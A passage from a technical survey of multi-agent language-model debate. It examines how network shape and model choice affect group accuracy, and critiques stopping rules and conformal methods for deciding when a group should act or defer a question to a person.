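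Between 22% and 68% of updates ended outside the range between the agent's initial belief and its peer's. Much of this was not social influence, because the models also changed their beliefs when asked to reconsider with no peer involved. Counting only updates that left the range in the opposite direction to those changes, the share was 38% for the smallest model and 4% to 13% for the other seven. In a seventh of the exchanges, the agent and its peer already held exactly the same belief, so nearly any change counted as leaving the range.

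A small drift can outweigh the starting beliefs if it repeats. If each round raises a group's average belief by 0.02, a group that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.9 after 30 rounds, and one that starts at 0.7 reaches certainty after 15. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, an exchange between two agents raised their average belief by about 0.10 whether the claim was true or false, so the model was drifting towards accepting claims in general. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average belief rose on true claims and fell on false ones.

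Dhayalkar ran 12 agents for eight rounds on complete, ring, star and small-world graphs. (A small-world graph has mostly local links and a few long ones.) DeGroot's averaging rule predicted single steps fairly well but could get a group's final belief wrong. On one false claim, Qwen2.5 3B agents lowered their belief, while the rule, started from the same beliefs, predicted a rise towards the initial mean. Changing the graph moved a group's final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

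This is good evidence that the model mattered more than the graph, but the experiment gave the graph little chance to matter:

- Each agent heard from one neighbour per round even on the complete graph, so a denser graph didn't bring it more information.
- The starting beliefs were random, so a hub was as likely to start too high as too low, and its extra influence would mostly cancel out over many runs.
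- The messages contained an estimate without any reasoning, so a correct agent had no way to show the others why it was right. In the experiments by Batra and colleagues described earlier, reasoning had more influence than the bare answer.

Dhayalkar also simulated 10,000 agents on 27 graphs, using the measured updates in place of real models. Algebraic connectivity, a standard measure of how well connected a graph is, explained none of the variation in the final average belief. This is consistent with the classical theory, which uses algebraic connectivity to predict how *fast* a group agrees. With 10,000 random starting beliefs, DeGroot's rule would also end close to the plain mean on most graphs. However, the simulated groups drifted away from that mean, which contradicts the theory.

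The wording of peers' estimates had a larger effect than the shape of the graph. Changing only the wording moved the final average belief by 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model, while the graph, starting beliefs and sequence of exchanges stayed the same.

### Accuracy on rings, stars and complete graphs

Han and colleagues report that more links make groups faster and more accurate. Their seven agents, connected in graphs that ranged from a two-way ring to a complete graph, judged 448 news claims. The groups deliberated until they agreed or reached ten rounds.

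Most of these comparisons used the updating formula discussed earlier, in which adding neighbours also reduces an agent's reliance on its own judgment. The researchers also ran the groups without the formula or any confidence scores, so agents only read one another's reports. The table gives accuracy and the average number of rounds to agreement for those runs.

| Neighbours | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
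|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 69%, 7.4 rounds | 71%, 6.9 | 70%, 6.7 |
| 3 | 71%, 6.8 | 73%, 6.2 | 72%, 6.1 |
| 4 | 72%, 6.2 | 74%, 5.7 | 73%, 5.6 |
| 5 | 73%, 5.8 | 75%, 5.2 | 74%, 5.3 |
| 6 (complete) | 74%, 5.4 | 76%, 5.0 | 75%, 5.1 |

All three models gained five points of accuracy from ring to complete graph and agreed up to two rounds sooner. Accuracy rose by the same steps for each model, which is surprisingly regular. Han and colleagues report their standard errors only as "< 0.09", or nine points, which is too loose to show whether a five-point gain is real. When the formula gave neighbours no weight, the gains were 3, 2 and 6 points.

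The researchers also warn that dense graphs can spread confident errors. In their example, seven agents on a complete graph assessed the claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. At first, four agents correctly answered that it was false, with slightly higher confidence than the three that answered true. By round 3, all seven answered true.

The formula can't have caused this, because applied to the first judgments, it would have kept all four correct agents on the right answer at any setting. They must have changed their minds after reading the others' explanations, which suggested that a spider might treat a person as the nearest cover. Han and colleagues don't show results for the same claim on a ring, so the example doesn't establish that fewer links would have protected the group.

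A hub can undo the advantage of having many agents. A GPT-4o hub that received reports from a mixture of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents was right 82% of the time, compared with 77% for a GPT-3.5 hub with a similar mixture. Hubs also agreed more often with outer agents that were copies of their own model. Han and colleagues see this as a bias towards similar reasoning, but copies tend to give the same answers anyway, so a hub that ignored every report would show the same pattern. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, centralised debate scored lowest, below a single agent.

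The case for sparse graphs dates to *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (June 2024). Six GPT-3.5 agents scored 66.0% on algebra problems when connected in a two-way ring and 64.0% when connected in a complete graph, and both graphs scored 84.5% on GSM8K. The ring used 42% to 44% fewer input tokens. Each test had only 100 questions, but the researchers started every graph from the same first answers, which removed much of the random variation.

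The researchers explained the result by showing an agent different numbers of solutions to three questions. Seeing more solutions helped when most were right and did harm when most were wrong. Agents in a ring see only their neighbours' solutions, so they get less help on easy questions but are harmed less on hard ones. Ring groups also took longer to agree, which left more time for corrections.

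A sparse graph uses fewer tokens per round, but it can use as many in total if agreement takes more rounds. In the runs without the formula, Han and colleagues' GPT-4o groups used about 9,900 tokens on the ring and 9,800 on the complete graph, because the ring needed more rounds.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, kept the number of links fixed and varied only which others each agent read. Eight copies of GPT-4o mini each read two others per round, for up to 14 rounds. A ring averaged 76.3% over five benchmarks, a small-world graph 77.1%, and two new random peers each round 76.9%. Three methods of switching between these patterns, including one that moved towards random links when agents disagreed or changed their answers often, scored 75.7% to 76.5%. A graph learned from practice questions scored 76.3%.

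Many of the printed scores, such as 90.67% with a standard deviation of 1.15, match what three runs of 50 questions would produce, although the paper reports five runs. With three runs or five, differences of about a point are too small to rank the graphs. The researchers repeated the main comparisons with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither the ring nor the switching rule had a clear advantage over random links in any of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

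PEAR, by contrast, beat randomly chosen critics by 5.7 points with the same number of links. Feng and colleagues choose critics by their stated confidence, whereas the switching rule in the other experiment uses only the group's overall disagreement, which doesn't distinguish between agents. An adaptive graph may need information about individual agents to be useful. PEAR's larger gain may also come from its unusually low baselines.

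### Criticism as a negative link

In DeGroot's model, a message always pulls an agent towards its sender. Javed (2026), in *Graph-Theoretic Agreement Framework for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gives critical links a negative weight instead. An agent's state $x_i$ is positive if it favours one answer, negative if it favours the other, and zero if it is undecided. With $\sigma_{ji}$ as the weight of the link from $j$ to $i$, the state changes at the rate

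$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_j \big(\sigma_{ji}\,x_j - |\sigma_{ji}|\,x_i\big)$$

A supportive link pulls agent $i$ towards $j$'s state, and a critical link pulls it towards the *opposite* of $j$'s state.

The outcome depends on whether the graph is *balanced*, meaning that every loop contains an even number of critical links. A graph of three agents is balanced if two support each other and both exchange criticism with the third, but not if all three criticise one another. Razaq and Altafini explain that under this kind of rule, a balanced group splits into two camps with opposite views, while in an unbalanced group every agent's state shrinks to zero.

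Neither result is useful agreement. Javed states that a group will settle on one shared answer if it has a single core of agents that influences everyone, the graph is balanced, and one camp has more total expertise than the other. This can't follow from the rule above, because the rule doesn't include expertise, and even if all the agents agreed, criticism would still push any agent receiving it towards the opposite answer. Javed also prints a second version of the rule with the opposite sign for critical links, under which states can grow without limit. This may be why the paper predicts runaway divergence in one place and a fade into indecision in another.

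Razaq and Altafini prefer a different rule, in which a negative link pushes an agent away from its neighbour's *current* belief. This rule doesn't push apart agents that already agree, so agreement can last. Suppose agent 1 starts at 0.5 and moves 40% of the way towards agent 2 each round, while agent 2 starts at 0.6 and moves away from agent 1 by 10% of the gap. The gap shrinks by 30% a round, and both end at about 0.63, above either starting belief. So a linear model with negative links can produce both the negative weights that Dhayalkar measured and beliefs outside the starting range, but it can't explain why agents that agree exactly would drift.

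Javed reports a test in which five copies of Llama 3 8B solved GSM8K problems. A single agent scored 78.1% and a majority vote 84.5%. When every agent criticised every other, the groups never agreed and scored 0.0%. A repaired graph made of overlapping groups of three scored 92.4%. The zero is plausible only if failure to agree counted as a wrong answer, since a single agent could solve most of the problems. The repair changes an agent's expertise weight by 0.15, but the description of the experiment doesn't explain how that would alter what a language model writes.

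PEAR casts doubt on the whole approach, because all its links carry criticism, yet its groups became more accurate over five rounds. In the accounting example, agent 3 criticised four agents and all of them switched to its answer, whereas a negative link would have pushed them away from it. Criticism that exposes a mistake usually draws an agent towards the critic's answer, so it acts more like a strong positive link.

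### How much of the conflict is real?

In both experiments that measured speed, groups with more links reached agreement sooner, as the classical theory predicts. The studies conflict about the final outcome, partly because they measure different things.

A change of 0.11 in belief is small compared with the effect of changing the model, but it can still change a group's answer. In Dhayalkar's experiment, the Mistral groups ended with an average belief of 0.47 in the false claims, so a change of that size could push them past 0.5, from rejection to acceptance. A graph could therefore have little effect on beliefs in general and still raise accuracy by a few points by changing the answers in close cases.

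The studies that support averaging also test it less strictly, because they fit the weights or the stubbornness to beliefs already observed. Dhayalkar instead fixed the weight at one half in advance and asked where the group would end up. An averaging rule can closely fit a group's beliefs after the fact even if nobody could have predicted the final belief from the graph.

The final belief depends on the starting beliefs and the agents' positions in the classical models, but mostly on the language model itself in the anchor model. This disagreement is unresolved. The evidence favours the anchor model for small language models that exchange bare numbers about facts. The main evidence against extending this to larger models is DeepSeek V3's close fit to DeGroot's rule, but that fit may arise because a model's own pull is weaker on matters of opinion.

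An experiment could distinguish the two models by changing the dissenter's position in the graph. Suppose six of seven agents start with a belief of 0.7 in some answer and one starts with 0.1. If the dissenter is on the outside of a star, DeGroot's rule with equal averaging predicts that the group will converge on 0.64. If the dissenter is the hub, it predicts 0.48, which changes the group's answer. If all seven agents are copies with the same anchor, the anchor model predicts the same final belief in both cases.

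Researchers could run this on questions where six copies of a model give the same wrong answer and one gives the right answer. They would keep the wording of all seven first answers and change only which agent starts with the right one. A third set of copies would revise alone for the same number of rounds, to show how the model's answers change without neighbours. Half the groups would exchange full reasoning and half only answers and confidence. If the two positions led to different answers on 15% of questions, about 470 questions would be enough to detect a five-point difference in accuracy.

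If groups settle on the right answer more often when the agent at the hub starts with it, designers have a reason to find the most reliable agent and put it there. If it makes no difference which agent starts with the right answer, they can choose the graph by cost alone.

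## How can a group know when to stop?

Agents on any graph could go on exchanging messages indefinitely, so every system needs a stopping rule. Most rules test whether the agents agree or have stopped changing their answers. Others use labelled questions, meaning questions with known answers, to estimate whether the group's answer is right. (Some systems leave the decision to a trained critic, as Fang and colleagues do.)

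### Agreement

The simplest rule is to stop when all agents give the same answer. How reliable this agreement is depends on when it happens. In *HCP-MAD*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B answer MMLU questions independently and stopped if the two answers matched. Otherwise, the models criticised each other's reasoning until they agreed or the debate stalled. If it stalled, five more agents voted.

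| How the question ended | Share of questions | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion | 80.1% | 92.2% | 980 |
| Agreement during discussion | 14.3% | 64.3% | 5,695 |
| Vote by extra agents | 5.6% | 62.2% | 6,736 |

Agreement between independent answers was much better evidence of correctness than agreement after discussion. This is partly because questions on which the models first disagree are harder. But a system that treats both kinds of agreement alike will still give too much weight to agreement after discussion.

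Nearly half of the system's mistakes came from questions on which the two models immediately agreed on a wrong answer, about 6% of all questions. Making the models debate after they had agreed doubled the number of tokens but left accuracy almost unchanged (86.4%, compared with 86.3% without the extra debate). When both models start with the same error, checking whether they agree can't detect it, and in this experiment discussion rarely corrected it.

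Large groups seldom agree completely, so Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, relax the requirement as the group grows. Their rule measures how divided the votes are with Shannon's entropy $H$, which is zero when all votes are the same. With $n$ agents and $K$ answer options, the debate ends when $H$ falls below a threshold $\theta$:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad \theta = \left(1 - e^{-0.14\,n}\right)\log_2 K$$

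Here $p_i$ is the share of agents that chose option $i$. The researchers picked the constant 0.14 because it gave the best accuracy on 100 practice questions from MMLU, which have four options. The formula gives these limits:

| Agents | Most divided vote that ends the debate, 4 options | The same, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3–0 | 2–1 |
| 5 | 3–2 | 2–2–1 |
| 7 | 5–1–1 | 2–2–2–1 |

With ten options, the rule can end a debate in a three-way tie, even though it is then supposed to return the answer with the most support. The threshold rises with the number of options even if no agent takes the extra ones seriously, so adding six absurd options to a four-option question would allow three agents to stop at 2–1 instead of only when unanimous. Entropy also ranks some votes oddly. Seven agents on a four-option question stop at 4–3 but continue at 4–2–1, where the leading answer has the same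 support and a bigger lead.

Bilgin and colleagues compared stopping rules on the same debates, which ran for up to five rounds. With seven agents on 100 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, the entropy rule scored 45.0% with Phi-4-mini and 47.0% with Llama 3.1 8B. Stopping at the first majority scored 43.2% and 46.4%, and waiting for unanimity scored 43.0% and 46.6%. These differences are within the variation between runs, but the entropy rule used about 30% fewer tokens than the majority rule and less than half as many as the unanimity rule, so the later rounds evidently added little. However, entropy is zero whenever all seven agents agree, even on a wrong answer, so like unanimity it can't reveal a shared error.

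Using a stronger model as judge raised accuracy for the weakest agents more than any way of counting votes. Three Phi-4-mini agents reached 67.2% accuracy on MMLU when GPT-5 mini scored their arguments, compared with 62.0% under the entropy rule. The judge added knowledge that the agents lacked.

### Stability

A group can also stop when further rounds no longer change the results. Hu and colleagues apply this idea to a whole set of questions at once. After each round $t$, they count how many of their seven judges are right on each question. They then fit a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions to those counts:

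$$S_t \sim w_t\,\text{BB}(7, \alpha_1, \beta_1) + (1-w_t)\,\text{BB}(7, \alpha_2, \beta_2)$$

A Beta-Binomial distribution describes the number of successes in seven attempts when the chance of success varies from question to question. Using two of them allows for one peak where most judges are right and another where most are wrong. The fit gives a curve $F_t$, the share of questions on which the judges' chance of being right is below any given level. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between this curve and the previous round's:

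$$D_t = \max_\psi \left|F_t(\psi) - F_{t-1}(\psi)\right|$$

The debates stop once $D_t$ has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. The rule requires two rounds because $D_t$ can rise again after one low value, as it did for Gemini 2.0 Flash on one benchmark. Across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, debates stopped after an average of 5.1 rounds instead of the full ten. Accuracy was unchanged in four combinations and fell by at most about one point in the other 18.

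Counting right judges requires an answer key, so nobody can apply this rule directly to new questions. A user could run it on labelled practice questions and then use the same number of rounds for other questions. The curve can also stay the same while answers keep changing. For example, $D_t$ is zero if 50 groups switch from all wrong to all right and another 50 do the opposite. Most groups ended with either seven right judges or none, so the rule is met as easily when many groups settle on wrong answers as when they settle on right ones.

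HCP-MAD's test for a stalled debate needs no labels and works on one question at a time. It checks the two agents' answers for two patterns. In a deadlock, both agents keep their differing answers. In a swap, each agent adopts the other's previous answer, which can happen because both revise at the same time. Each pattern has a counter that goes up by one when the pattern occurs and resets to zero when it doesn't. When either counter reaches two, the system brings in the extra voters. Some solve the question from scratch, while a larger number read a summary of the debate first.

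On MMLU, this test cut tokens per question from 2,753 to 1,977, and accuracy was 86.3% with it and 86.0% without. On GPQA-Diamond, it cut tokens by 11% and raised accuracy from 51.5% to 54.0%, a difference of five questions. A stalled debate is fairly easy to recognise, but if one agent gives in to the other's wrong answer, the pair agrees and neither counter changes. About 5% of all MMLU questions ended this way.

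Free text needs a different test, since two drafts are rarely identical. In Shrivastava (2026), *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, a writer and a critic, both Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions from HotpotQA using supplied passages. As in SelfOrg, a small separate model converted each draft into a vector, here $e_t$, and the rule measured the distance between successive drafts:

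$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1})$$

The loop stops after two consecutive distances below 0.06. For the question of whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped at the fourth draft.

On 60 test questions, this rule used 38% fewer tokens than six fixed rounds and scored only 0.004 lower on quality, which another Llama 3.1 8B judge rated from 0 to 1. However, returning the first draft used 86% fewer tokens and scored 0.030 higher. A version that also asked the judge each round whether quality was still rising used more than twice as many tokens as the six fixed rounds, with no gain.

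Choosing the best-rated draft for each question in hindsight would have scored 0.115 higher than always taking the sixth. Shrivastava concludes that finding the best round is the real open problem. Some of that gap probably comes from noise in the ratings, because the highest of six noisy ratings will usually exceed the sixth draft's rating even if all six drafts are equally good. Random errors with a standard deviation of about 0.09 could produce the whole gap.

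### Wald's sequential test

A fixed threshold ignores how strong the evidence is. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, adds up evidence for two competing hypotheses and stops when the total is large enough in either direction. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applies it to debates. After each round, a judge model gives a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for how closely the agents' positions match. One curve, $f_1$, describes the scores expected if the group has usefully converged, and another, $f_0$, those expected if it has not. The running total after $R$ rounds is

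$$\Lambda_R = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \log\frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}$$

The debate stops with a consensus if $\Lambda_R$ reaches $\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$, and stops without one if $\Lambda_R$ falls to $\log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$. Here $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of wrongly declaring a consensus and $\beta$ is the accepted chance of missing one. If both are 5%, the limits are 2.94 and −2.94.

In Morandi's worked example, $f_1$ is a Beta(6, 3) curve, centred on 0.67, and $f_0$ is Beta(3.5, 6), centred on 0.37. A score of 0.85 contributes 4.71, so the debate stops after one round. A score of 0.65 contributes 1.50, but a second 0.65 brings the total to 2.99 and ends the debate. A first score of 0.20 contributes −3.93, and the system reports that the agents aren't converging.

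The error limits hold if the scores in different rounds are independent once the true hypothesis is fixed. This assumption fails when agents read one another's messages. In simulations with a correlation of 0.6 between successive rounds, the two error rates rose to 6.5% and 7.2%, which is tolerable. The simulations needed only about 2.5 rounds on average, but Morandi chose the simulations' curves to produce roughly that number, so it isn't evidence of how many rounds real debates need.

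The paper also tests real models. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debated 200 questions each from GSM8K and MMLU for up to eight rounds, with Opus 4.6 as the judge. This time Morandi fitted $f_1$ to practice debates that ended in a right answer and $f_0$ to those that ended in a wrong one.

| Rule | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K model calls | MMLU accuracy | MMLU model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
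| Vote on first answers | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five fixed rounds | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Wald's test | 97.0% | 4.1 | 94.2% | 32 |

On GSM8K, the test nearly always stopped the debate after one round. On MMLU, debates ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions because the judge's scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The scores averaged 0.95 in practice debates that ended in a wrong answer and 0.93 in those that ended in a right one. Morandi reasonably treats this as a useful warning, since the practice questions show that the judge is uninformative before anyone relies on it.

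The practice sets had only 40 questions each, however. A group that gets 99% of GSM8K right would usually produce at most one wrong debate in 40, so the curve for wrong answers on that benchmark must be based on very few examples. On both benchmarks, a vote without discussion was at least as accurate and needed the fewest calls.

### Whether to start at all

If discussion often adds nothing, the most useful decision may be whether to discuss at all. In *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026), one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent answers a question, argues for a plausible alternative, and states its confidence in each. A program then extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words, readability and the number of verbs. A small neural network turns these and the stated confidence into a score $p$. If $p$ is below 0.7, three agents with different personas debate the question. Otherwise the single agent's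 answer stands.

The researchers trained the network on two benchmarks and tested it on six others. The table gives the three that use only text.

| Benchmark | One agent | Always debate | iMAD | Share debated by iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 13.5% |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 7.5% |
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 21.9% |

Selective debate can beat constant debate because it avoids some right-to-wrong changes. On GSM8K, debating every question corrected 19.1% of answers but turned another 14.0% from right to wrong. iMAD, which debates only some questions, kept 16.2 percentage points of the corrections and avoided 11.3 points of the new errors. It used about 1,000 tokens per question instead of 3,400.

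The GSM8K result may be largely due to errors that were unusually easy to spot. Gemini scored 71.3%, while a single agent using Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 87.1% on the same benchmark in Choi and colleagues' experiments. This gap suggests that something in the set-up, perhaps the limit of 512 tokens per response, was causing failures. A classifier would easily recognise a response that was cut off.

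On MMLU, debate would have corrected 6.9% of the answers, but iMAD skipped it for about half of those. Fan, Yoon and Ji explain that wrong answers to short factual questions often sound fluent and confident, so the classifier has few signs of hesitation to detect. They also count skipping debate as a good decision when the answer would have stayed wrong anyway. On MedQA, this happened on 10.5% of questions, which saved tokens but still left the user with a wrong answer.

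### Keeping more than one answer

A system can avoid some of these errors if it is allowed to hand a question to a person. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang et al., April 2026) proposes Conformal Social Choice, a method for deciding when to do this. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the system averages each option's probabilities across agents. It then keeps every option whose average reaches a cutoff. If exactly one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none remain, a person reviews the whole question.

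Suppose the cutoff is 0.3 and the pooled probabilities for three options are 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07. Two options are above the cutoff, so a person decides. If another round moves the probabilities to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, only one option is above the cutoff and the system acts.

The system uses labelled questions to set the cutoff. Suppose there are 99 of them and the goal is to keep the right answer at least 95% of the time. The system gives each question a score of 1 minus the pooled probability of its *right* answer, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The 95th score becomes $\hat q$, and the cutoff is $1-\hat q$. If a new question comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. So the pooled probability of its right answer is at or above the cutoff at least 95% of the time, however badly calibrated the agents are.

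In the four-round MMLU-Pro experiment described earlier, three models reached a wrong consensus on 586 questions. In the final round, with a target of 95%, the method kept more than one option on 81.9% of those questions and on 31.9% of the questions where the consensus was right.

| Subject | Options kept, on average | Wrong consensus flagged | Right consensus flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.0 | 11.4% | 0.6% |
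| Physics | 1.3 | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Engineering | 3.8 | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Law | 6.9 | 97.5% | 95.9% |

The overall figure was 81.9%, but results differed widely between subjects, and the method was most useful in physics. In law the agents sometimes gave the right answer almost no probability, which lowered the cutoff to 0.003, so the method flagged nearly everything, right or wrong. In mathematics the group was already right about 94% of the time, so keeping one option almost met the 95% target, and the method missed 31 of the 35 wrong consensuses.

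Across all eight subjects, people would have to review about 1,575 of the 4,020 unanimous answers to catch 480 wrong ones. About 96% of the unflagged answers would be correct, compared with 85% of all unanimous answers.

A much simpler rule, flagging every answer with a pooled probability below 0.95, does nearly as well. It flags 79.4% of wrong consensuses and 26.8% of right ones. The conformal method catches about 15 more errors but leads to about 175 more unnecessary reviews. Unlike the simpler rule, it also provides the guarantee and a shortlist for the reviewer.

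That guarantee covers how often the set contains the right answer across all questions, not how often the answer is right when only one option remains. Suppose the set has one option on 20% of questions, and 5% of all sets lack the right answer. If all the sets that lack it have only one option, a quarter of the automatic answers are wrong, even though coverage is exactly 95%.

The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance. In practice, a system would stop as soon as one option remains, which gives a wrong option several chances to be the only one left. Wang and colleagues tested this policy without claiming a guarantee for it. Answers accepted before the last round were right 90.0% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the subject, compared with 67.9% to 94.9% when the system stopped once the agents were unanimous. The improvement comes from acting on fewer and easier questions.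 In law, the system acted on only 6.2% of the questions.

The figure of 81.9% doesn't describe this policy either, because the policy could already have accepted a wrong answer in an earlier round.

### Acting within an error budget

Several of the same researchers tackle the choice of round in Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, which appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The user sets a budget $\beta$, the largest acceptable chance that the system acts *and* is wrong. After each round, the system summarises the debate by two numbers, the top pooled probability and its lead over the next option. It then finds the $k$ labelled questions with the most similar numbers at that round. If $\hat q_k$ is the share of these on which the group was right, the system computes

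$$L = \max_k \left[\hat q_k - b_k - \sqrt{\frac{\log(T m/\delta)}{2k}}\,\right]$$

The term $b_k$ allows for differences between the neighbours and the new question, and the square root allows for chance. There are $T = 4$ rounds, and $m = 3$ values are tried for $k$ (128, 256 and 512). The system acts as soon as $L \geq 1-\alpha$, and hands the question to a person if that never happens.

The budget has three parts, $\beta = \delta + \alpha + \varepsilon$. The researchers set $\delta$, the chance that any of the 12 bounds fails, to 3%. They set $\varepsilon$, an allowance for what the two-number summary leaves out, to 2%. The rest is $\alpha$. Because $\delta$ covers every round at once, the bounds remain valid whichever round the system picks.

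Suppose the group was right on 500 of the 512 nearest questions, or 97.7%, and $b_k$ is 2 points. Subtracting $b_k$ and the 7.6-point allowance for chance gives an $L$ of 88%. With a budget of 20%, $\alpha$ is 15% and the system acts, because $L$ exceeds 85%. With a budget of 15%, $L$ would have to reach 90%, so the system continues or defers.

With these settings, the system never acts on a budget below about 12.6%, because $L$ could not exceed 92.4% even if all 512 neighbours were right and $b_k$ were zero. On ARC-Challenge, the group's final answers are wrong about 5% of the time, so acting on every question would already satisfy any budget this method can use.

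Wang and colleagues report that on the benchmarks where the method acted, it used 9% to 12% of its budget. It handled up to 84% of questions automatically and answered up to 96% of those correctly. But they had chosen each budget so that wrong actions on practice questions used at most 10% of it, which largely explains the low usage. They also acknowledge in their conference abstract that simple thresholds, once tuned for each task, can match the quality of the accepted answers. They see the method's advantage as fixing the operating point before deployment, under stated assumptions.

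The assumption behind $\varepsilon$ is hard to accept. It requires that knowing the full transcript would never lower the estimated chance of a right answer by more than 2 percentage points. But a transcript usually identifies the question, and if the question has one right answer, the transcript determines whether the group is right.

The proof would still hold under a weaker assumption, that questions still open at a given round are about as likely to end right as other questions with the same summary. Even this is doubtful, because the labelled neighbours at round 3 include easy questions on which the system would have acted at the start. On LogiQA, a collection of logic questions, answer sets that had one option before any discussion contained the right answer 91% of the time, compared with about 81% for sets that first shrank to one option in the last two rounds. A late answer may therefore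 look safer than it is when the system compares it with early ones.

### A guarantee at a round chosen from the data

Wang and colleagues suggest extending their guarantee by either calibrating all the rounds together or using methods whose guarantees hold at any stopping time. Wald's limits have this second kind of guarantee, but a version for debates would have to account for the dependence between rounds.

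A system can calibrate all the rounds together by recording, for each labelled question, the *lowest* pooled probability that the right answer had in any round. If the right answer had 0.40, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.95, the system records 0.40. It then uses the same ranking argument as before to set one cutoff for all rounds, so that at least 95% of new questions will have a lowest value above it. For those questions, the right answer is in every round's set, so it is in the set at whatever round the system stops. The cutoff is lower than it would be if each round were calibrated separately, which leaves more options and sends more questions to people.

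This still guarantees coverage, not the accuracy of automatic answers. To bound their error rate, a user can fix the whole procedure in advance, including the models, prompts, graph and stopping rule, and run it on fresh labelled questions. If the procedure answers 500 of them automatically and gets 10 wrong, the user can be 95% confident that its error rate on automatic answers is below about 3.4%. This works for any stopping rule, even plain unanimity, because the test treats the group and its rule as a single system.

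The fresh questions must come from the same source as the questions the system will later face, and any change to the procedure requires a new test. The bound is also an average, so the system could do well over all subjects but poorly in law. A separate test for law would require many labelled questions. If the system answers only 6.2% of legal questions automatically, it needs about 8,000 labelled ones to produce 500 automatic answers.
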